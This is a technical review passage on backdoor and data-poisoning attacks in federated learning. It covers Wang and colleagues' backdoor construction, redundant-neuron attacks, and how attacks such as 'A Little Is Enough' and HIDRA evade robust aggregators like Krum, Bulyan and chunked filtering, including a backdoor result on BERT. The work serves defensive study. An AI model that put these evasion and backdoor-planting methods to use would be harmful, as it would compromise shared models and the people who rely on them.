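Wang and colleagues derived the existence of backdoors differently, from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to make a trained model answer wrongly. A backdoor instead changes the model so that it answers wrongly on the unchanged input. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which an adversarial example can be converted into a backdoor.

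The construction changes a single layer of a fully connected network. Let $W_l$ be that layer's weights, and let $x^{(l)}$ be the list of numbers that enter the layer when the network reads an input $x$. The new weights $W'_l$ have to satisfy

$$W'_l\,x^{(l)} = W_l\,x^{(l)} \ \text{ for clean } x, \qquad W'_l\,x^{(l)} = W_l\,\tilde{x}^{(l)} \ \text{ for backdoor } x$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the adversarial version of $x$. On clean inputs the layer's output stays the same, so the final answer does too. On a backdoor input, the layer now produces what it used to produce for the adversarial version, and the unchanged later layers turn that into the wrong answer.

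Whether such weights exist depends on the *activation matrix*, which has one row for every clean or backdoor input and one column for every number entering the layer. If no row is a weighted sum of other rows (the matrix has *full row rank*), the layer can treat every input independently and a solution exists. The smallest solution satisfies

$$\lVert W'_l - W_l \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_b}}{\rho_l}$$

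Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change needed to make an adversarial example, $n_b$ is the number of backdoor inputs and $\rho_l$ is the activation matrix's smallest singular value, which is close to zero when some row is nearly a weighted sum of the others. The bound assumes that no layer amplifies the signal passing through it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 784 backdoor inputs, the bound is 5.6 when $\rho_l = 0.5$ and 56 when $\rho_l = 0.05$.

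The proof also gives a lower bound on the change this construction needs, which grows as the backdoor input gets closer to a clean one inside the network. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason for attackers to choose rare inputs, which are less likely to have close neighbours among the clean data.

### What the rank condition says about width

A matrix can have full row rank only if it has at least as many columns as rows. Widening the previous layer adds columns, so a wide layer can meet the condition for more inputs than a narrow one.

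This condition is demanding at realistic scale, although Wang and colleagues describe the conditions for their result as "mild". It requires the activation matrix to have at least as many columns as rows. The last layer of their standard VGG-9 receives 512 numbers, which gives 512 columns, while the 50,000 training images and 784 backdoor images would give 50,784 rows. Doubling the width gives 1,024 columns, about a fiftieth of the number required. At standard width, the backdoor images alone outnumber the columns. The theorem doesn't apply at that layer for any of the widths they tested, so it can't account for their experimental result.

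The attack succeeded anyway because full row rank is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-number classifier, clean points at (2, 0) and (−3, 0) and a triggered point at (2, 1) give a matrix with three rows and two columns, which cannot have full row rank. Yet adding (0, −5) to the weights leaves both clean scores unchanged and flips the triggered one. The clean rows can be linearly dependent, as long as the triggered row is not a linear combination of them. The direction the clean rows leave unused also gives the classifier its memorization capacity.

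Real attackers need even less spare capacity than the theorem requires, because a backdoored model only has to keep the right labels on clean inputs, not the layer's exact outputs.

The bound also doesn't show that a wider network needs a smaller change. Adding columns to a fixed activation matrix can't reduce its smallest singular value, which favours the attacker. But a wider network trained from scratch has different activations throughout, and fooling it may take larger changes, which would raise $\varepsilon$. Even a larger bound wouldn't prove that the network was safer, since some other weight change might be much smaller.

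### Redundant neurons

In a network, a neuron that stays at zero on ordinary inputs is like the free second weight. Its outgoing weights multiply zero on those inputs, so they can take any value without affecting the answers. But they can change the answer for an input that activates the neuron.

Like Neurotoxin, several other attacks on federated learning rely on little-used parts of the network. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning*, observed that training changed only a small share of a network's neurons and that most stayed close to zero. They confined the attacker's task to this "redundant space" and reported a high attack success rate. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, used the same principle with a single malicious client. By changing about 10% of the neurons, their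 attack achieved a success rate above 90% in retinal disease detection and face recognition. In loan-status prediction, it lowered main-task accuracy by about 4.3%, compared with about 21.3% for an earlier method that scaled up a change to the whole model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the redundancy to overparameterisation, the practice of giving networks far more parameters than the task seems to need. But a neuron that hardly changes between rounds may be idle, or it may have finished learning something the main task depends on, and late in training most neurons change little. Only the idle neurons provide spare capacity, and they are also the ones a server could prune with little harm to the main task.

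An attack concentrated in a few neurons can use important neurons instead of spare ones. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) put untargeted poisoning into a small subnetwork chosen for its importance, and raised error rates by up to seven times.

### From existence to planting

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train the two-number classifier, starting from the weights (1, 0). The tenth is malicious and sends the update (0, −5). After averaging, the weights are (1, −0.5), and the triggered point (2, 1) scores 1.5, which is still a "yes". The backdoor is possible, but the attacker hasn't planted it yet.

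If the attacker sends the same update each time it takes part, the score falls by 0.5 per appearance and turns negative at the fifth. If the server clips updates to length 1, the score turns negative at the 21st. The honest rounds in between make no difference, because the honest clients' second number is always zero, so their training never changes the second weight. In this idealised case, averaging and clipping only delay the attacker. Wang and colleagues also found in experiments that attacking less often slowed the backdoor, but that it still succeeded if training went on long enough.

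In real networks, the backdoor is less separate from the rest of the model. Honest training changes the earlier layers, so a neuron that is idle in one round may be active fifty rounds later. Many systems also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and would gradually erase even an unused weight. Shi and colleagues warn that averaging can overwrite an ordinary backdoor in the round the attacker submits it.

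A malicious client also knows less than Manoj and Blum's attacker, who generally knows the distribution of the clean data. The client sees only its own examples and the shared model. If its data occupy 10 dimensions and all the clients' data together occupy 60, then other clients' data use 50 of the directions that look unused to it. A backdoor in one of those directions would reduce the other clients' accuracy. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that scaled-up attacks reduce accuracy because they push the shared model towards one trained on a single client's data. Heterogeneity across clients therefore uses up spare capacity, so the same network can have much more of it in one federation than in another.

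Parameter count also leaves out where the parameters are and which of them a client may change. In the digit network with two hidden layers of 200 units, doubling the width of both layers lets the later layers meet the rank condition for up to 400 inputs instead of 200. Adding a third layer of 200 units also adds parameters but does not raise the limit.

Freezing everything except the output layer can only reduce the memorization capacity available to an attacker, but may not eliminate it, because Wang and colleagues' construction needs to change only one layer. If a triggered image activates the 200 frozen features in a combination that ordinary digits never produce, a client that trains only the output layer could still plant a backdoor. Honest training might also disturb that backdoor less than it would in a fully trainable network, because frozen features don't shift between rounds.

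## Does a larger model weaken the server's robust averaging?

A server that replaces the plain average with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum limits how far malicious clients can move the model. This limit loosens as the update dimension $d$ grows, because an attacker can make a small change to every parameter at once. Other rules avoid most of this loosening in theory, but their early practical versions did not.

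The quantity at stake is the *aggregation error*, the distance between what the server computes under attack and the average of the honest updates.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose a model has a single parameter, for which 90% of the clients send 0 and 10% send 3.33. If all the clients are honest, the correct average is 0.33, and the values have a standard deviation of 1. If the 10% are malicious, the correct average is 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. In general, when a fraction $e$ of the clients could be malicious, the two possible correct averages differ by about $\sqrt{e}$ standard deviations, which is 0.32 for $e = 0.1$.

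Now suppose the attacker causes a shift of that size on all $d$ parameters. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest updates on each parameter, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the combined shift:

$$\sqrt{d \times (\sqrt{e}\,\sigma)^2} = \sigma\sqrt{ed}$$

With 10% malicious clients and a million parameters, that is about $316\sigma$.

Even with a shift that large, a malicious update can lie closer to the honest average than the honest updates do. If each of an honest update's million parameters is off by about $\sigma$, the whole update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 1{,}000\sigma$ from the average. A malicious update that is off by about $0.32\sigma$ on every parameter lies only $316\sigma$ away, so a server that ranked updates by distance would rate it as more reliable than the honest ones.

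Krum compares the updates with one another and fails in the same way. If honest clients' deviations are independent, two honest updates are about $1{,}414\sigma$ apart, while the malicious one is only about $1{,}049\sigma$ from each of them. Krum can therefore pick the malicious update and return it without averaging it with any others, with an error of $316\sigma$.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, described an attack that puts all the deviation a distance-based rule allows into one parameter. When honest updates lie $1{,}000\sigma$ from the average, a change of $300\sigma$ to a single parameter doesn't look unusual, but it can ruin the model. Their remedy, *Bulyan*, applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates, then takes a trimmed average of that set for each parameter, which removes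 the extreme value. In exchange, Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious clients, just under a quarter of the total.

Trimming is much less effective against an attacker who changes every parameter slightly. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, kept each malicious value within the normal spread of honest values and evaded Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. With 20% of the participants malicious, they cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. They also planted backdoors without hurting ordinary accuracy. A change of one standard deviation ($\sigma$) per parameter was sometimes enough, and the attacker could estimate $\sigma$ from the malicious participants' own data. All the participants in these tests drew their data from the same distribution. Participants in a real federation differ more, which makes $\sigma$ larger and lets the attacker make larger changes undetected.

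### Why some published bounds seem not to depend on d

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median each have a worst-case error of at least order $\sigma\sqrt{ed}$, where $e$ is the fraction of malicious clients and $d$ is the number of parameters. The constant is smaller for well-behaved data. If honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and 10% of clients push upwards, the median moves to the 56th percentile of the honest values. This shifts each parameter by $0.14\sigma$. Over a million parameters, the total shift is $140\sigma$ in Euclidean distance, and it still grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

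Yin and colleagues leave the number of parameters, $d$, out of the error rates they highlight for the median and trimmed mean, and warn that their full results may not depend on $d$ in the best possible way. Part of the dependence comes from their measure of honest variation, the *total variance*, which is the sum of the variances of all the parameters. If every parameter has variance 1, the total variance is $d$, and its square root, which appears in the bound, is $\sqrt{d}$.

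*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also criticizes the usual definition of a robust rule for "an obfuscation of the dependency on the dimension". The paper measures variation among honest clients along the direction in which it is greatest. When the million parameters vary independently with variance 1, the total variance is a million, but the variance in any one direction is 1. A rule whose error depends on that smaller number can improve on the usual guarantee by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$.

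### How filtering finds the attacker

*Filtering* is a rule of this kind. It works because the attacker's small changes all point the same way, while honest deviations mostly cancel. A typical honest update lies $1{,}000\sigma$ from the honest average overall, but only about $1\sigma$ from it along a line through that average in the direction of the attack. The malicious update lies $316\sigma$ out along the same line, which makes it an obvious outlier there even though it looks ordinary on any one parameter.

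The server doesn't know the direction in advance, so it searches for the one along which the updates vary most. If the variance there exceeds a threshold, the server removes updates at random, with those furthest out along that direction the most likely to be removed. It then repeats the process on the remaining updates, because an attacker may have spread malicious updates over several directions. Once the greatest variance falls below the threshold, the server averages the updates that are left.

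This works because moving an average creates variance. To shift the average by $\delta$, a fraction $e$ of the updates has to lie about $\delta/e$ away, which adds a variance of roughly

$$e\left(\frac{\delta}{e}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{e}$$

If the server tolerates only a variance of order $\sigma^2$, then $\delta$ can be at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{e}$, regardless of $d$. With 10% malicious clients, the limit is about $0.32\sigma$ instead of $316\sigma$.

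However, $\sigma^2$ now stands for the greatest variance of the honest updates in any direction, which can be very large when there are few clients. Suppose there are 100 clients and a million independent parameters, each with standard deviation $s$ across honest clients. Along the line from the average to one honest client's update, that client lies $1{,}000s$ out and nearly everyone else is close to zero, so the variance is about $1{,}000^2s^2/100 = 10{,}000s^2$. Ten malicious clients, each $316s$ out in a shared direction, add only about $9{,}000s^2$. A filter loose enough to keep the honest clients would also keep the malicious ones, which would shift the average by about $32s$. With 10,000 clients and the same share of malicious ones, the greatest honest variance falls to about $120s^2$, and the attack stands out.

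The "dimension-free" guarantee therefore holds only if the number of clients grows with the model or honest updates vary mainly in a few directions. Zhu and colleagues allow for this in their filter, whose threshold includes a term that grows with $d$ and shrinks with the number of clients.

They also prove a limit that applies to every rule. With $m$ clients holding $n$ examples each, the error in the learned parameters is, in the worst case, at least of order

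$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{n} + \frac{d}{mn}}$$

The attackers account for the term $e/n$, which doesn't depend on $d$. The other term is the ordinary sampling error from estimating $d$ numbers from $mn$ examples, which remains even when every client is honest. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and a million parameters, the sampling error is about 316 times as large as the unavoidable effect of the attack. However, an attacker can choose a harmful direction, while sampling error would point in one only by chance. The result also assumes an error surface shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

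### The cost of filtering, and what chunks give away

For a model with $d$ parameters, the textbook way to find the direction of greatest variance uses a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns and takes a number of operations proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With the same cubic scaling, a small image network with 320,000 parameters would need 57 days to find one direction in one round, and its table would have more than 100 billion entries.

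Practical versions therefore cut each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filter every chunk separately. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Filtering and a related rule called No-Regret withstood every attack they tried, while each of the other rules they compared in that test failed against at least one.

Chunking has a weakness that those attacks didn't exploit. The limit on how far an attacker can move the result applies to each chunk separately, so an attacker can push to the limit in all of them. By Pythagoras again, the total error across $c$ chunks is then $\sqrt{c}$ times the error in one. The network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks and about 18 times the error of a single chunk, while one with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks and about 41 times the error. Since the number of chunks is proportional to $d$, the error again grows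 as $\sqrt{d}$.

The following figures leave out constants and assume that the greatest honest variance in any direction is $\sigma^2$.

| Rule | Error from the attack | 10% malicious, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | $\sigma\sqrt{ed}$ | $316\sigma$ |
| Filtering in chunks of 1,000 | $\sigma\sqrt{ed/1000}$ | $10\sigma$ |
| Filtering the whole update | $\sigma\sqrt{e}$ | $0.32\sigma$ |

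By this estimate, chunked filtering is still better than the median, but its error grows at the same rate. In practice, it may leave the attacker more room than the table suggests, because implementations have used one threshold for every chunk, set by the chunk in which honest updates vary most. That threshold is looser than the other chunks need.

### The HIDRA experiments

Choudhary and colleagues built an untargeted attack, HIDRA, that exploits this weakness. They tested it on convolutional networks trained by 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and gave every client data from the same distribution. The networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) had 320,000 parameters each, and the one for CIFAR-10 had 1.7 million.

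Against chunked filtering, the attack cut accuracy on the digits from 94% to 7%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It cut accuracy by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. In several of these tests, a model that would have reached over 80% ended up below 10%, while earlier attacks in the same setup lowered accuracy by less than 5%. No-Regret did no better on the two smaller networks and was too slow to test on the larger one.

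The main results assume that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own. When the attacker saw only the updates of the clients it controlled, the attack against filtering lowered accuracy by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack lost more than half its effect. Choudhary and colleagues describe the difference between the two settings as relatively small, which is true only of the two small networks. The attack on CIFAR-10 also weakened with fewer malicious clients, lowering accuracy by a little over 20% when 10% of the clients were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, 5% were enough to ruin the model.

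These results don't show whether larger models are easier to ruin. The measured aggregation error grew with the number of dimensions almost exactly as the theory predicts, but accuracy fell less in the larger network. That network also had a different dataset, learning rate and number of rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. None of the experiments trained small and large versions of one network on the same task.

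### Is the bottleneck unavoidable?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the amount of computation is unavoidable. They prove that, for a certain family of inputs, any rule whose error does not depend on the dimension could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance with little extra computation. A fast rule would therefore also give a fast way to find that direction.

With few clients, however, the server can find the direction of greatest variance quickly. That direction is a combination of the clients' updates, so the server can compute it from a table that compares each pair of clients instead of each pair of parameters. This takes about $m^2d$ operations for $m$ clients. With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is 10 billion operations, which take seconds, compared with a billion billion for $d^3$. Choudhary and colleagues give nearly the same figure for approximate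 methods in their footnotes. The bottleneck is serious when the numbers of clients and parameters are both large, for example with 100,000 clients in a round, but their own experiments had 100 clients, so chunking there was an implementation choice rather than a necessity.

Statisticians had also proposed filters whose running time grows almost in proportion to $d$, and Zhu and colleagues cite them as a way to reduce computation. Choudhary and colleagues reply that these filters are fast only in theory. One filter's running time includes a factor of $1/e^6$, which is a million when 10% of clients are malicious. That filter also relies on a kind of optimisation software that they don't know to be efficient at this scale.

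*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025), which shares two authors with HIDRA, offers a more practical answer. It introduces *RandEigen*, which first compresses every update by a random projection. Each compressed number is a random mixture of all the original parameters, and a modest number of these mixtures preserves the distances between updates almost exactly. With the paper's settings, an update with 134 million parameters shrinks to about 1,900 numbers. The server finds the direction of greatest variance among these short vectors, removes outliers, and averages the full-length updates that remain. RandEigen has no preset threshold and stops when removing more updates no longer lowers the greatest variance.

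Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 100 clients on small image networks and with 20 clients on BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters. In the table below, 20% of the clients carry out the HIDRA attack, except in the "no attack" column, which gives the accuracy of plain averaging when all clients are honest.

| Task | No attack | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
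| Digits (MNIST) | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | 94.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with about 37 for chunked filtering. Without any attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. It worked about as well on BERT as on the image networks, even though BERT has several hundred times as many parameters.

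RandEigen's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It assumes that fewer than one client in twelve is malicious, while the experiments had one in five. It also limits the error to $\sqrt{20}\,(2/e + 2)$ times the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. With 5% malicious clients, that factor is 188. For the median, $\sqrt{ed}$ is 224 at a million parameters, so RandEigen's guarantee is hardly an improvement at that size, although the median's figure leaves out constants. At BERT's size, $\sqrt{ed}$ is about 2,600, and the improvement is substantial. The RandEigen bound gets worse as the share of malicious clients falls, which suggests that it is far from tight.

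HIDRA was also an easy test for RandEigen, because it exploits chunks and a known threshold, and RandEigen has neither. None of the attacks in the federated tests targeted RandEigen's own stopping rule. Success against attacks built for other defences is limited reassurance, since Baruch and colleagues beat Bulyan the year after it was published. Other researchers have still started to use RandEigen. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) adopts it as its robust aggregator and notes that earlier filters had to split each layer of the network into chunks of 1,000.

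A server can also defend itself with a small clean dataset of its own. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, propose that the server identify the few directions in which the clients' updates vary suspiciously, estimate the update in those directions from the clean data, and use the clients' average in every other direction. Because the clean data are needed for only a few directions, the error depends much less on $d$ than in earlier methods that relied on clean data, and the scheme can work even when most clients are malicious. However, the attacker must not know the clean data, and the server must hold some, which federated learning is often meant to avoid.

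The problem remains open for simpler rules such as *signSGD*, in which each client sends only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the server takes a majority vote. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) works out how many malicious clients signSGD can tolerate, but lists very high dimension as an unresolved weakness of both signSGD and the standard theory of robust learning.

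### When a larger error does more damage

A longer error is worse only if the honest update doesn't grow in proportion. Suppose the honest clients' average update moves every parameter by $0.1\sigma$. With a million parameters, that update has a length of $100\sigma$, and the attacker's shift of $316\sigma$ is about three times as long. With four million parameters, the lengths are $200\sigma$ and $632\sigma$, and the ratio is the same because both grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

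The error's $\sqrt{d}$ growth doesn't cancel if the useful part of the update stays in a fixed number of parameters while the rest add only disagreement between clients. The honest signal then keeps its length as the model grows, and the attacker's shift overwhelms it. But if a wider network changes each parameter less, $\sigma$ shrinks, and when it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the error $\sigma\sqrt{ed}$ doesn't grow. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much honest clients agree.

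The $\sqrt{d}$ results assume an attacker who knows the server's rule and the honest updates, but attacks can work with less knowledge. Baruch and colleagues needed only the malicious participants' own data, and HIDRA needed little more on the smaller networks. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help much either, since Baruch and colleagues used the same malicious updates against all the defences. The common objection that the $\sqrt{d}$ results describe a worst case still has some force, as the CIFAR-10 result with limited knowledge shows.

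Since $d$ counts only the parameters that clients may change, a server can lower it without shrinking the model. Freezing all but the 2,010 parameters in the digit network's output layer reduces $\sqrt{d}$ from 446 to 45, which cuts the median's worst-case error by a factor of ten if $\sigma$ stays the same. The server could also filter the whole update at once instead of in chunks, since even the textbook method would take about a second to find a direction, based on HIDRA's timing.

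All of this matters more for an attacker who wants to wreck the model than for one who wants to plant a backdoor. In the two-number classifier example, the attacker succeeded with shifts of only 0.5 at a time. A rule that tolerates an error of that size doesn't prevent the attack, even if its error barely depends on $d$. Filtering can still stop backdoors whose updates stand out. On BERT, RandEigen reduced the success rate of one backdoor attack from 100% to 6.6%. But Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that shift the average only slightly each round and reach their goal over many rounds.

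## Is there a best model size when some of the training data is poisoned?

The quality of the finished model depends on more than how far an attacker can move one update. A larger model can also fit the honest data better, which might outweigh the extra room it gives the attacker. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studied this trade-off in simple models. Under attack, the models improved with size up to a point and then got worse, and that point came earlier with more poisoned data.

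Hoang considers a single pool of training data with $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones, which the trainer can't tell apart. For each example, the trainer computes a *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change that would alter the error on that example fastest. The trainer then combines the gradients with a robust rule instead of a plain average. This resembles a federation in which every client holds one example.

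The theory covers linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, and logistic regression, which turns such a sum into the probability of a "yes". Both have one parameter per input, and training can change all of them, so $d$ is both the parameter count and the update dimension. With a plain average, model size makes no difference, because a single poisoned example can make any model the attacker chooses the best fit at any $d$.

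### Choosing the final model

Hoang's theorem is about the geometric median and the clipped mean, which clips each gradient and then averages. It assumes that the honest inputs are *isotropic*, meaning that no direction in the input space is more likely than any other. The attacker picks a target model. If

$$d \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 2/d$, some set of $P$ poisoned examples makes the target a *stationary point*, where the combined gradient is zero and training stops. The theorem also requires at least 1,024 parameters and $H \ge 6272\,d\ln d$. The target can be a useless model or one with a backdoor.

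Both rules still prevent a minority of poisoned examples from pushing the combined gradient arbitrarily far. But a small push is enough to hold the model at the target, because the poisoned examples only have to cancel the honest ones, whose combined pull is weak in high dimensions.

Each honest example pulls a large model only weakly toward improvement, because its gradient lies along its own input, and a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to the direction that would improve the model. If every gradient is scaled to length 1, on average at most about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ of that length points in the improving direction, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Over a million honest examples, this adds up to at most about 80,000 with 100 parameters, but only 8,000 with 10,000 parameters. A poisoned example can put its whole length in one direction, so the attacker needs about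 a tenth as many poisoned examples against the larger model.

The other parts of the honest gradients mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of length about $\sqrt{H}$. Combining the two by Pythagoras gives a rough estimate of the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs:

$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.64\,H^2}{d} + H}$$

An attacker can poison linear regression that uses the geometric median by giving ordinary-looking inputs the labels that the target model would assign. These examples have zero gradient at the target, and they keep the geometric median at zero as long as the honest pull is no longer than $P$. Hoang argues that label-only attacks are generally $\sqrt{d}$ times weaker because the attacker can't choose the gradient's direction. This attack is an exception because it doesn't need unusual inputs.

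A stationary point matters only if training reaches it. With clipping, linear regression training reaches one if the steps are small enough, because the clipped gradients are the gradients of a bowl-shaped error surface, where every stationary point is a lowest point.

In logistic regression with the geometric median, by contrast, an attacker who poisons a fixed set of examples can freeze training at its starting point, which ruins the model, but can't make it settle at a chosen model. Whether the geometric median is zero depends only on the directions of the gradients, and each example's inputs and label fix that direction whatever the current model is. The poisoned examples therefore stop training either at every model or at none. A malicious client that sends new numbers in each round doesn't face this restriction.

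### What 1% of poison can do

Hoang considers a case with 100 honest examples for each poisoned one. The formula gives $169 \times 100^2$, or about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with more than a few million parameters are highly insecure if they train on web data.

The theorem's condition on $H$ weakens this conclusion. At 1.7 million parameters, $6272\,d\ln d$ is about 150 billion, so the theorem applies only with at least that many honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Few linear models train on close to that much data.

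For smaller datasets, Hoang offers a variant that requires $P \ge 728\sqrt{H\ln d}$. The constant seems to be missing a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, since the steps of the proof give about 1,030. The inequality at the end of the proof is more precise and works for any $H$:

$$P \ge 56\sqrt{2H\ln d} + \frac{12H}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With a million honest examples and 1.7 million parameters, the attacker would need about 309,000 poisoned examples, or 31 for every 100 honest ones. With one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the inequality can't hold at any model size unless there are at least 1.4 billion honest examples.

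These requirements come mostly from generous safety margins in the proof. The table compares them with the rough estimate above for a million honest examples.

| Parameters | Poisoned examples the proof requires | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360,000 | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 307,000 | 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 306,000 | 1,300 |

By the rough estimate, 10,000 poisoned examples are enough once the model has about 6,400 parameters, so a model with far fewer than 1.7 million parameters may not be safe. The theorem also doesn't prove that a model with 1.7 million parameters is vulnerable on a realistic dataset.

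### Where accuracy peaks

Hoang's experiments test ordinary damage instead of complete control. The synthetic ones used 5,000 honest examples, each with 5,000 inputs for linear regression or 1,000 for logistic regression. The true weight of the $i$-th input was $1/\sqrt{i}$, so the early inputs mattered most. Hoang varied the model's size by giving it only the first $d$ inputs.

The defences were the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and the theorem doesn't apply to either. The attacker's gradients pushed the model directly away from the right answer and were multiplied by 1,000. Hoang averaged the results over ten random datasets.

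Under attack, the error fell and then rose as the model grew, eventually exceeding that of an untrained model with every weight at zero. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 did serious harm. The median held up better, but poisoning less than 1% of the data still did serious harm, even in logistic models with only 1,000 parameters. By the theorem's formula, an attacker with two poisoned examples would need a model with about a billion parameters to gain full control, so the damage starts at far smaller sizes.

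The best model size fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. Hoang plots the curves but doesn't list the best sizes, and conjectures that the best size is closely connected to the ratio $H/P$.

A simple calculation suggests why. In the linear experiment, the first 100 inputs carry 57% of the signal (measured by squared weights) and the first 1,000 carry 82%, so each further input adds less. The attacker's gain doesn't tail off in this way. The worst-case aggregation error of the median and the trimmed mean grows as $\sqrt{ed}$, where $e$ is now the poisoned fraction of the examples, so the squared error grows as $ed$. If honest gradients vary by a fixed amount on each parameter, the total is roughly

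$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{5000}{d} + c\,e\,d$$

for some constant $c$. The first term is the cost of the inputs left out, and the second is the damage from the attack. The total is lowest at $d = 1/(2ce)$, so doubling the share of poison halves the best size. If $c$ were 0.5, the best size would be 1,000 parameters with 0.1% of poison and 100 parameters with 1%.

This peak exists because the later inputs carry less signal. If every input carried the same amount, both terms would change linearly, and it would be best to use either all the inputs or none.

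Hoang also tested image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each image passed through a layer of random, frozen weights, and training changed only the output layer, which had up to about 30,000 parameters. With the trimmed mean and one or two poisoned gradients in every batch of 1,000, the error was again lowest at an intermediate size and very high for the largest models. This error was cross-entropy, which rises steeply with confident mistakes, so we can't tell from a high value how many images the model got wrong.

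Poison caused only part of the rise in error. The logistic models overfitted even on clean data, and the median added some error of its own. The effect of poison is clearest in linear regression with the trimmed mean. Without poison, its error vanished at full size, so the attack alone made a smaller model better.

None of these experiments separates total capacity from update dimension. Removing inputs or random features reduces both, so the results can't show whether a large model would do equally well if the trainer froze most of it.

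### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer accurately, no defence with a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

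The intuition comes from drawing the $n$ examples needed to learn a task at random from a training set of $N$. If $N/n$ of the training examples are poisoned, the draw contains one of them on average, so a learner can rarely get enough clean data to learn the task. With 50,000 training examples, a learner could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned examples if the task takes 500 examples to learn, but only about 10 if it takes 5,000.

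Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this scaling in three artificial settings. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match $k$ groups to $k$ labels. It needs about $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats it. In the hardest, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for $m$ inputs, so it needs about $m$ examples, and poisoning about $1/m$ of the data defeats it. In the third, the inputs in each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud. When an input is almost as close to a second class as to its own, the learner needs more data and an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples.

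The evidence on real images comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a defence that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. One added example can change only one model. If 150 of 250 models vote for "cat" and 60 for "dog", an attacker has to switch about 45 votes to change the answer. Splitting the data into more parts gives the defender more votes but leaves less data for each model.

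With better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the individual models needed only half the data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third of it on a set of German traffic signs. The defence could then split the data into more parts, which doubled the number of poisoned examples it provably tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

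This supports the link between data efficiency and robustness, but doesn't rule out a better defence. A nearest-neighbour defence seemed to be a counterexample, because it tolerated far more poison on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang, Levine and Feizi used a nearest-neighbour method inside their own voting scheme, the scheme became about as robust as that defence, which suggests that the advantage had come from a more data-efficient learner.

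Hoang overstates the conjecture by citing it as proof that the lethal dose falls as models become more expressive. Most of the conjecture is unproved, and $n$ describes the best learner for a task, not the size of a particular model. A flexible model trained from scratch may need more examples, which would make it more vulnerable to poisoning. But if a larger model learns the task from fewer examples, by the same reasoning it can tolerate more poison.

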